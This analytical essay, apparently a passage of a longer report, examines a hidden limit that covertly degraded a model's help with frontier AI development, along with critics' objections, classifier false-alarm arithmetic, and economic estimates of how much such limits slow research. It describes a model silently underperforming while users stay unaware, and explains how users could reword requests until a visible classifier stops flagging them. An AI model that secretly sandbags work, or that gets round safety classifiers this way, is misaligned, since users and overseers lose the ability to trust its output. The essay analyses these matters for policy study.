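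The third method uses steering vectors, lists of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations while it writes. Researchers often calculate one by running the model on two sets of text and subtracting the average activations:

v = average activations on set 1 − average activations on set 2

new activations = old activations + c·v

If set 1 contained careless GPU code and set 2 contained expert GPU code, adding v might push the model towards careless code. The number c sets the strength. If it is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model may stop making sense. (This example is invented, and Anthropic may have used quite different vectors.)

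Weakening the model this way without causing other problems seems to have been difficult. Anthropic says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. With the version Anthropic launched, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the restrictions. This doesn't show how much worse the restricted answers were, or whether answers on related topics also got worse.

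### The objections

Most critics objected to the secrecy more than to the limit. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was within its rights to restrict its models. He found the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a similar filter for AI research. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". He could no longer trust Fable 5 for his own work, and thought the hidden limit was more about protecting Anthropic's lead than about safety.

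Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Ball thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while restricting everyone else. He proposed instead that the company with the best model give everyone else access but agree not to use it for frontier research itself. This might slow the leader, but competitors could use the model to overtake it, and the frontier would then advance anyway. Howard's criticism is stronger than his proposal, because Anthropic's exemption for itself makes sense on safety grounds only if its safeguards are better than its competitors'.

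The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, said Fable 5 was degrading its work on GPU inference. Inference, which means running a trained model, wasn't one of Anthropic's three examples. The limit may have covered more than those examples suggested, the system may have flagged this work by mistake, or Fable 5 may have given some bad answers. These explanations are very hard to tell apart when the limit is hidden, so users can suspect sabotage whenever the model does badly.

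Academic researchers worried about how the limit would affect tests of the model. Mint's *Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* quotes Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who said the guardrail had met with "uniform disdain". If a model can do 60% of the tasks in a test of AI research skills, but a hidden limit halves its success rate on a quarter of the tasks, it will score 52.5%. Safety researchers use tests like this to track how close AI systems are to automating AI research, so the limit could make them underestimate a risk they are measuring.

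A hidden limit may also affect safety researchers more than the people it targets. A capabilities team can give Fable 5 and another model the same kernel task, time the results and notice if Fable 5 does suspiciously badly. A safety researcher who asks for help interpreting an ambiguous experiment has no similar test for the answer, so they may never find out if the system flags their request by mistake.

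### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic stopped keeping the restriction secret but still defended it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said bans on using a model to build competing systems are standard in the industry. It also cited national security. The United States and its allies have an advantage in frontier chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and Anthropic didn't want Claude to help adversaries optimize their own chips.

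According to the technology news site Silicon Canals, Anthropic said it intended to limit help with data pipelines for frontier-scale language models and kernels for certain non-standard chips. This is narrower than a ban on kernel writing, so a researcher who needs a sparse autoencoder kernel for an Nvidia GPU should be unaffected, if the classifier can distinguish that request from the restricted ones.

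### The change to a visible fallback

Late on 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It also apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", and it updated the system card on 11 June. According to the original card, the hidden version did not switch users to a weaker model, although some news reports, including those by Quiroz-Gutierrez and The Next Web, describe it that way.

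Users now see different results depending on how they reach the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers automatically and the app tells the user which model replied. Through the main programming interface, the system blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback. An unattended research agent could therefore stop partway through a job if its developer hasn't planned for blocked requests.

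The change answered Lambert's main objection, although he wrote that it didn't fully restore trust. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. He also quotes Anthropic's explanation for initially hiding the limit. According to Anthropic, a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it to find out what gets past. A hidden one could be targeted more narrowly and launched quickly, with very few false alarms.

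### Why visible limits cause more false alarms

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the requests it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose 300 of a million requests are about building a frontier language model. A classifier that detects 90% of them will flag 270. If it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,700 requests, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so about 79% of its 1,270 flags will be wrong.

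Anthropic describes a two-stage design for its cybersecurity classifiers that helps reduce such errors. A probe checks Fable's activations on every request and sends suspicious requests to a separate language model for closer review. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and the language model clears 90% of those, the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, as in the example.

A developer can make a classifier stricter or more lenient. The table compares three invented settings on the same million requests. The last column assumes that a user keeps rewording a request the classifier is meant to catch, and that each version has an independent chance of getting through.

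| Real targets detected | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong | Chance that at least one of ten versions gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01% | 180 | 100 | 36% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 270 | 1,000 | 79% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 297 | 9,997 | 97% | 10% |

The lenient setting could work for a hidden limit, because users can't tell which requests it has caught and so when to reword them. With a visible limit, they can keep rewording a request until the notification stops appearing. Only the strictest setting stops most of these users, and it produces a hundred times as many false alarms as the lenient one. The true trade-off may be less severe, because real attempts aren't independent and Anthropic could suspend accounts that repeatedly set off the classifier.

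This supports Anthropic's explanation, but it doesn't show that the hidden limit was accurate. If the estimate of 0.03% of traffic was right, the false-alarm rate can't have been much above 0.03%, but most of the flags could still have been wrong. In its revised description of the safeguards, Anthropic drops the estimate and says it prioritized robustness and coverage so that it could launch sooner. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

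The best-known false alarms came from the biology filter. The question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, though Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. Mint describes a user who got a refusal when asking about mitochondria. These cases show how broad a filter can be when a company is in a hurry to launch, but they don't show how often the language-model filter makes mistakes.

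### How much help does the fallback withhold?

A user whose request falls back loses only the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's task of speeding up the code that trains a small language model gives some idea of its size. Mythos 5, which has the same parameters as Fable 5, averaged a speed-up of 69.6 times, and Opus 4.8 averaged 32.6 times. Code from Opus 4.8 would therefore take about twice as long to run. (Anthropic ran both on a corrected version of the test, on which Mythos Preview scored 60.8 instead of the roughly 52 in the company's earlier account.)

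A user might close part of this gap by simply telling Opus 4.8 to keep going. Anthropic found that the model typically stopped after one round of follow-up optimization and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to the best from Opus 4.7, which averaged a speedup of 50.7 times.

The gap can also shrink over time, because Anthropic's rule makes the most recent Opus model the fallback. If Anthropic followed it, Claude Opus 5 became the fallback once it came out. In Prime Intellect's August speedrun tests, Opus 5 achieved about two-thirds of Fable 5's improvement.

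Those tests also suggest that the limit still allowed a lot of capabilities research. Assuming Prime Intellect had ordinary access, Fable 5 could spend days improving the training of small language models, even though the same methods might work on larger ones. This fits Anthropic's statement that the limit should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

Performance on ordinary programming hardly dropped either. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, Fable 5 scored 80% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. The difference was larger on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, where Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of the Terminal-Bench trials, but that figure includes fallbacks from all the safeguards, and most may have come from the cybersecurity filter.

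### What it tested, and what it may cost safety researchers

Because the skill stayed in the model, this tested whether a developer can recognise the requests it wants to limit, not whether it can make a model bad at research engineering. Filtering requests avoids the problem that engineering skills overlap inside a model, but the requests overlap too. Much of the code for a project like Tice and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* would look the same as code for a small commercial model, and a classifier can't detect how the user intends to use the result.

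Many other safety projects should be easier to distinguish from work on building language models. Anthropic's card describes typical internal work, including two tasks that don't require a pretraining pipeline or a new chip. An interpretability researcher had Claude build and test steering vectors, and an engineer had it translate safety evaluation prompts into six languages.

No outside study appears to have measured how the limit affects safety researchers. The average false-alarm rate across all traffic would be a poor guide, because false alarms are most likely on requests that resemble the ones the filter targets. Suppose 20,000 of the million requests in the earlier example involve machine learning, and all 1,000 false alarms fall among them. About 5% of legitimate machine-learning requests would then set off the filter. A project with 50 requests would have a greater than 90% chance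 of at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent. In practice they would probably cluster, so some projects would set off the filter repeatedly and others not at all.

A developer can change a request filter quickly. Anthropic replaced the hidden limit within days, whereas restoring a skill filtered out of pretraining could require a new training run. A developer can also exempt particular people from the filter. Anthropic planned to give vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5's biology abilities, and it could do the same for safety researchers who need help with large training runs. But deciding who counts as a safety researcher would be hard because so many projects serve both safety and capabilities.

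Filtering requests also reduces privacy. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run Fable 5's new classifiers, and for up to two years if it flags a policy violation. Microsoft restricted internal use of the model for this reason. Research groups with confidential data or unpublished results may have similar concerns.

### Later models and other developers

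Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The summary and introduction of its *System Card* (2026) describe safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but not the limit on language-model development, which the Fable 5 card described in its introduction. Anthropic may have dropped the limit, or kept it but given it less prominence. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

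In Wu and colleagues' infrastructure tests, safety errors cut short half of Claude Opus 5.5's tasks. This evidence is less direct because the errors don't show which safeguard was responsible, and it could have been the cybersecurity filter. Still, Anthropic's filters clearly interrupted some legitimate infrastructure work after the Fable 5 dispute.

It is less clear whether other developers have done anything similar. Many have terms that forbid customers to build competing models, but they may not use classifiers to enforce those terms. Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's, even after Anthropic made the limit visible.

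## How much time would weakening these skills buy, and are there better ways?

A developer can try to slow capabilities research by removing a skill from a model or by blocking requests that use it. The time this gains depends both on working hours, as in Amdahl's law, and on how short of chips the researchers are.

### Research as a mix of labour and computing power

A simple production function treats research as needing both:

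output = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

L is research labour from both people and AI systems. K is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. The formula is only an illustration of a case where neither input easily replaces the other.

If AI models raise L to 10, output rises only to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 1.8, and even unlimited labour would raise it only to 2. If the models also write better kernels and training software, and so get 1.5 times as much out of the same chips, output rises to 1 / (0.05 + 0.33) = 2.6.

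Without the efficiency skills, output would stay at 1.8, and work the full models could finish in a year would take about 17 months. Halving the labour instead, from 10 to 5, would add only about a month and a half. Efficiency skills matter most when chips are scarce compared with labour.

The weakened model would also do less of the work. In the earlier example with Amdahl's law, a capabilities team whose model lost one specialised skill worked about 2.7 times as fast as a team without AI, instead of ten times as fast. With L at 2.7 and K at 1, output is about 1.5, and the year's work takes 21 months. This estimate assumes that people do the missing engineering at their old speed and that the company hires nobody to help.

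The delay also shrinks as a dangerous capability gets closer. Losing the efficiency gain would add about ten months if the full models were two years away from that capability, but less than three months if they were six months away.

### How easily can labour replace computing power?

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, extra labour is useless without extra chips. At a high value, a team that is short of chips can make up for it with more labour. The formula above is the case σ = 0.5 of a more general one:

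output = (0.5·L^ρ + 0.5·K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how much σ matters. The last column is the delay to a year's work if a limit removes the whole 1.5-times gain in effective compute and nothing else. (For σ = 0 and σ = 1, the numbers are the values that the formula approaches.)

| σ | Output with 10× labour | Output with 10× labour and 1.5× effective compute | Delay to a year's work |
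|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5 months |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3 months |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 1 month |

The evidence doesn't narrow this range much. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was about 2.6 based on each company's total research computing, but roughly zero after allowing for the growing size of frontier models, which makes each full-scale experiment more expensive. Four companies over ten years is also very little data, and in that time no company had ten times the labour with the same chips.

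The dispute is mostly about whether progress requires experiments close to full size. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that abundant AI labour could design better experiments and learn more from small ones. The optimizer Muon supports his argument, since it came from a contest to train a tiny model. But the researchers Forethought had interviewed earlier expected computing power to remain a bottleneck, and the largest efficiency gains seem to come from ideas whose benefits grow with scale.

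Nobody knows L very well either. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, used several economic models to estimate the effect on researchers' output. If each line of code is as useful as before, every model gives more than a twofold increase.

To see why, suppose researchers spend half their time coding and need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would free up only half their time, so research and code could at most double. If they merge eight times as much code and all of it is useful, they must be finding ways to replace other work with code. However, AI-written code may be longer or less valuable. Kwa also presents the conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR dispute. The conclusion concerns researchers' own output, which grows faster than research as a whole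 if computing power doesn't keep up. In the illustrative formula, twice the labour gives an output of 1.3, and eight times gives 1.8.

### A ceiling on better use of the same chips

Better kernels and distributed training raise K by using more of each chip's capacity. A training run at 40% utilization could become at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast with the same calculations at the same precision, but real runs don't get close to 100%. Going from 40% to the 55.2% that ByteDance reported for MegaScale would make the run 1.38 times as fast. In the illustrative formula, that gain raises output from 1.8 to 2.4 when labour is ten times as plentiful.

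A gain like this also leaves less room for the next one. A run at 55% of its chips' peak throughput can become at most another 1.8 times as fast, so better use of the same chips can't keep doubling the speed of research, however good the models get at it.

Lower precision or a better method can speed up training beyond what higher utilization alone would allow. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a team that can switch without harming its model gets a higher peak speed. A better optimizer, architecture or dataset reduces the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability, which utilization doesn't measure. If a developer weakened a model only at kernels and distributed training, these other ways to speed up training would still be available.

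The ceiling is also a poor guide to what a limit would withhold in practice, because people have already tuned the important code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel by 23% but cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. With ten times the labour, a 1% gain in effective compute is worth about three days a year. Today's models are better than the ones AlphaEvolve used, so they may find more speedups. Reinforcement learning may also have more room for improvement, because generating text often uses much less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does. But no company has published how much of its recent gain in utilization came from AI.

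### What can fill the gap?

If a model were made worse at writing kernels, people could still write them. Suppose a frontier company spends $1 billion a year on computing. An engineer who costs $1 million and cuts that spending by 1% saves the company ten times what they cost. The same 1% would save a safety group with a $1 million computing budget only $10,000. Frontier companies, which weakening the model is meant to slow, could therefore have a good substitute for it when small safety groups don't. Good kernel engineers are scarce, though, so even a rich company might need years to replace everything a strong model could do.

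Specialised software can do some of the remaining work. Free search programs already choose hyperparameters about as well as a language model, and similar programs can try hundreds of tile sizes for a kernel. These programs can't invent something like FlashAttention, because they only search among options that a person has written down.

Other AI models are probably the most important substitute. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote faster kernels than the human experts did. If Anthropic alone weakened Claude, its customers could use Astra for kernels and Claude for everything else. A company could also fine-tune a small model to write kernels and let a weakened general model call it as a tool. A limit that applies only to customers, like the one on Fable 5, does not slow the developer's own research.

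If substitutes recover half of the 1.5-times gain, K is 1.25, output is 2.2, and the five-month delay to a year's work falls to two months. If they recover nine-tenths, the delay falls to about 11 days.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how much AI already speeds up capabilities research. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

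METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, this index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

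Bot Mutiny reports that METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR did the analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times, and that METR's result is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

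METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI would have added about 80% of the old pace and other causes about 20%. AI helped mostly by assisting people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

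In informal Slack polls in October, staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the latest internal model as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. In the illustrative formula, for example, 12 times the labour with the same effective compute gives only 1.85 times the output.

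Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR, which also saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, said that the public version understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

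### Is it just more computing power?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised the hidden limit on Fable 5, responded in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He now works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. He points out that Anthropic also uses compute to run its models, which write software, design experiments, generate training data and analyse results. Every frontier company has enormously increased this use of compute since METR's comparison period.

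Ball is probably right about this, but it doesn't contradict METR. Chips that run AI agents produce research labour, so they raise L, and this is part of what METR means when it credits AI. The objection matters more for future progress. If each increase in AI labour needs more chips, progress will slow when growth in the chip supply slows. This dependence on chips also means that fast serving software speeds research in two ways, by making both AI labour and experiments cheaper.

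The old rate of progress might also be a poor baseline. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence that AI progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models have improved two to three times as fast as others. METR's comparison period began before reasoning models were common, and METR warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow.

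The choice of tests could also affect how fast an index rises. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks than Epoch AI's own version. If so, Anthropic's index would rise faster when developers concentrate on those skills, even if their models improved no faster at anything else.

### Which skills did the work?

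METR's published findings don't show how much time weakening these skills would gain, because a doubling of progress fits several quite different explanations. In the illustrative formula with σ = 0.5, four times the labour gives an output of only 1.6, and reaching 2 also requires a 1.33-times gain in effective compute. With σ = 1, four times the labour is enough without any gain in efficiency. Weakening the efficiency skills would therefore remove a fifth of the output in the first case and none in the second.

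METR had some of the data needed to tell these cases apart. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of what it could see, which includes past improvements in utilization, the efficiency of running models, and data efficiency. But the public report has no breakdown by stage of training or by skill. McCandlish's reason for withholding such details makes sense if they would show competitors where to invest, but without them outsiders can't judge which skills a limit should target, or whether an existing limit targets the right ones.

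A useful version of the study would report each source of progress separately. For example, if utilization rose from 40% to 50% over the year and AI agents made most of the changes that raised it, that would be direct evidence that kernels and distributed training matter. If utilization hardly changed while agents ran ten times as many experiments, experiment design and everyday programming would be more likely explanations for the progress.

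### What less efficient computing costs safety research

Safety researchers use chips too, so they also lose something when a model gets worse at saving computing power. Suppose safety research depends less on chips than capabilities research does:

safety output = 1 / (0.8/L + 0.2/K)

The table compares how much each kind of research gains from a 1.5-times increase in effective compute, and therefore how much it would lose without that increase.

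| Labour, compared with today | Gain for capabilities research | Gain for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | 7% |
| 10× | 43% | 31% |
| 100× | 49% | 47% |

At today's level of labour, capabilities research gains almost three times as much from efficiency skills as safety research does, but with a hundred times as much labour the gains are nearly equal. When labour is abundant, most research time goes to waiting for chips, even in research that needs few of them. Weakening a model's efficiency skills would then slow both kinds of research by about the same factor, just when people might most want to slow only capabilities research.

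A slowdown that affects capabilities and safety research equally can still be useful, because governments need time to pass laws and negotiate agreements, and AI may not speed that up much. But the benefit then comes from slowing AI research in general, which a developer could do more simply by training fewer or smaller models.

The table also assumes that safety teams bear the full effect of inefficient software. A company could protect them by giving them more chips. Monitoring would be harder to protect, because its cost rises with the amount of AI work to be checked. If serving software is less efficient, a company with a fixed safety budget can check less of what its agents do.

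### Restricting the training of automated AI researchers

A rule that binds every company would solve the problem of customers switching to another model. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes giving an international project a monopoly on training runs that exceed a set amount of computing and aim to produce AI able to meaningfully automate machine-learning research and engineering, or chip design. The monopoly would also cover other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes.

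Forethought describes two ways to do this. In the first, companies would need permission for any run above the threshold, and would get it if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to try to improve the automation of AI research. In the second, companies could do large runs without permission, but it would be illegal to make a large model that meaningfully improves that automation. Forethought considers the permission system more restrictive and the ban riskier.

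Forethought thinks enforcement looks feasible because only a few companies can afford such runs. Inspectors could test a model's abilities regularly during training, or work inside the company. Cheating would risk severe penalties, and companies that complied could still make large profits from other kinds of AI. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race, since they would still get many of the benefits of advanced AI.

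It is hard to define which models the proposal should cover. A reader commenting on it asked what would count as AI that can meaningfully do this research. Forethought compares the problem to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law can list every form of it. But fraud usually involves an intention to deceive, whereas a company can produce a capable research engineer just by training a good general programmer. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Depending on how strict it is, a rule might therefore ban nearly every frontier model or none.

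A company that wanted to sell a strong programming model under this rule would have to selectively weaken its AI research skills, with all the technical problems that involves. Forethought also worries that outsiders could fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. METR's experience with GPT-4o suggests that such fine-tuning could be cheap for kernels. The proposal's chief advantage is that it would apply to everyone, though it is explicitly unfinished.

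### Is AI-assisted AI research a harm at all?

Ball thinks fear of AI improving AI is leading to bad policy. He distinguishes two kinds of recursion. Weak recursion means a technology helps make better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion means a technology can plan and develop its successor on its own. Ball supports laws to keep people in control of AI development, but sees almost no evidence that strong recursion is under way. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specify them.

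He accepts that weak recursion could make AI much more capable within about a year and raise serious risks. He still opposes banning it, because the same progress could produce new medicines and materials. Companies also need AI for safety work such as monitoring agents, improving cybersecurity and interpreting models. Instead, he favours outside evaluators inside the largest companies, reports on worrying incidents, strong cybersecurity and audits.

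This is a good argument against banning AI from AI research, but a weaker one against limiting a few engineering skills, because such limits would still allow most of the uses Ball wants to protect. The distinction between weak and strong recursion could also give false comfort. If AI takes over one task after another, a company may move from weak to strong recursion without an obvious point to stop. In its interviews, METR already found early signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

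### Strengthening other skills

A developer could leave the model's engineering skills alone and try to improve the skills that safety research lacks. Better research judgement would help, but it would speed up capabilities research as well. Forethought suggests skills further from machine learning, including forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and help with finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could pay for work on these skills through grants, prizes or a promise to buy a system that reaches a certain standard.

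These skills could help with work that faster programming doesn't shorten. In an earlier example, safety work took 5.5 years and capabilities work took five, because four years of the safety work went to negotiations and similar tasks that AI couldn't speed up. If AI help cut those four years to three, safety work would take 4.5 years and finish first.

Whether AI can do that is very uncertain. Negotiations often stall because the parties want different things, and better analysis won't necessarily change that. Forecasting and planning skills would also help a company decide which capabilities research to fund. Still, a failed attempt would hurt safety researchers less than if a developer tried to remove a programming skill and damaged others too.

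### Earlier access and more chips

Another option is to let safety researchers use each new model before capabilities researchers do. Suppose a new model makes safety research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, and safety teams get it three months early while capabilities teams keep using the old one. Safety teams would gain the equivalent of an extra month and a half of work with the old model. This approach doesn't require weakening any of the model's skills.

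To give safety researchers early access to a new model, the company would have to decide who counts as a safety researcher, as it would when granting exemptions from a request filter. Capabilities teams could also adopt any better training methods that the safety teams developed with the new model. The company would lose part of its lead by keeping a better model from most of its researchers, so it would be tempted to give them access sooner whenever a competitor caught up. Extending early access to outside researchers would help more people but make leaks and misuse more likely.

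Early access also does less for teams that are short of chips. In Anthropic's sample week, about 6% of its research computing went to safety work. Raising that to 12% would double the chips for safety research and take about 6% away from everything else. In the illustrative formulas with ten times the labour, this shift would raise safety output by 56% and cut capabilities output by 6%. Losing the 1.5-times efficiency gain would instead cut capabilities output by 30% and safety output by 24%.

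Moving chips therefore looks much better for safety research, though it slows capabilities research far less. The 56% also assumes that safety teams have enough good experiments to run, which may not be true. Outsiders would also struggle to verify that a company kept its promise. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the study midway, before METR reached a conclusion.
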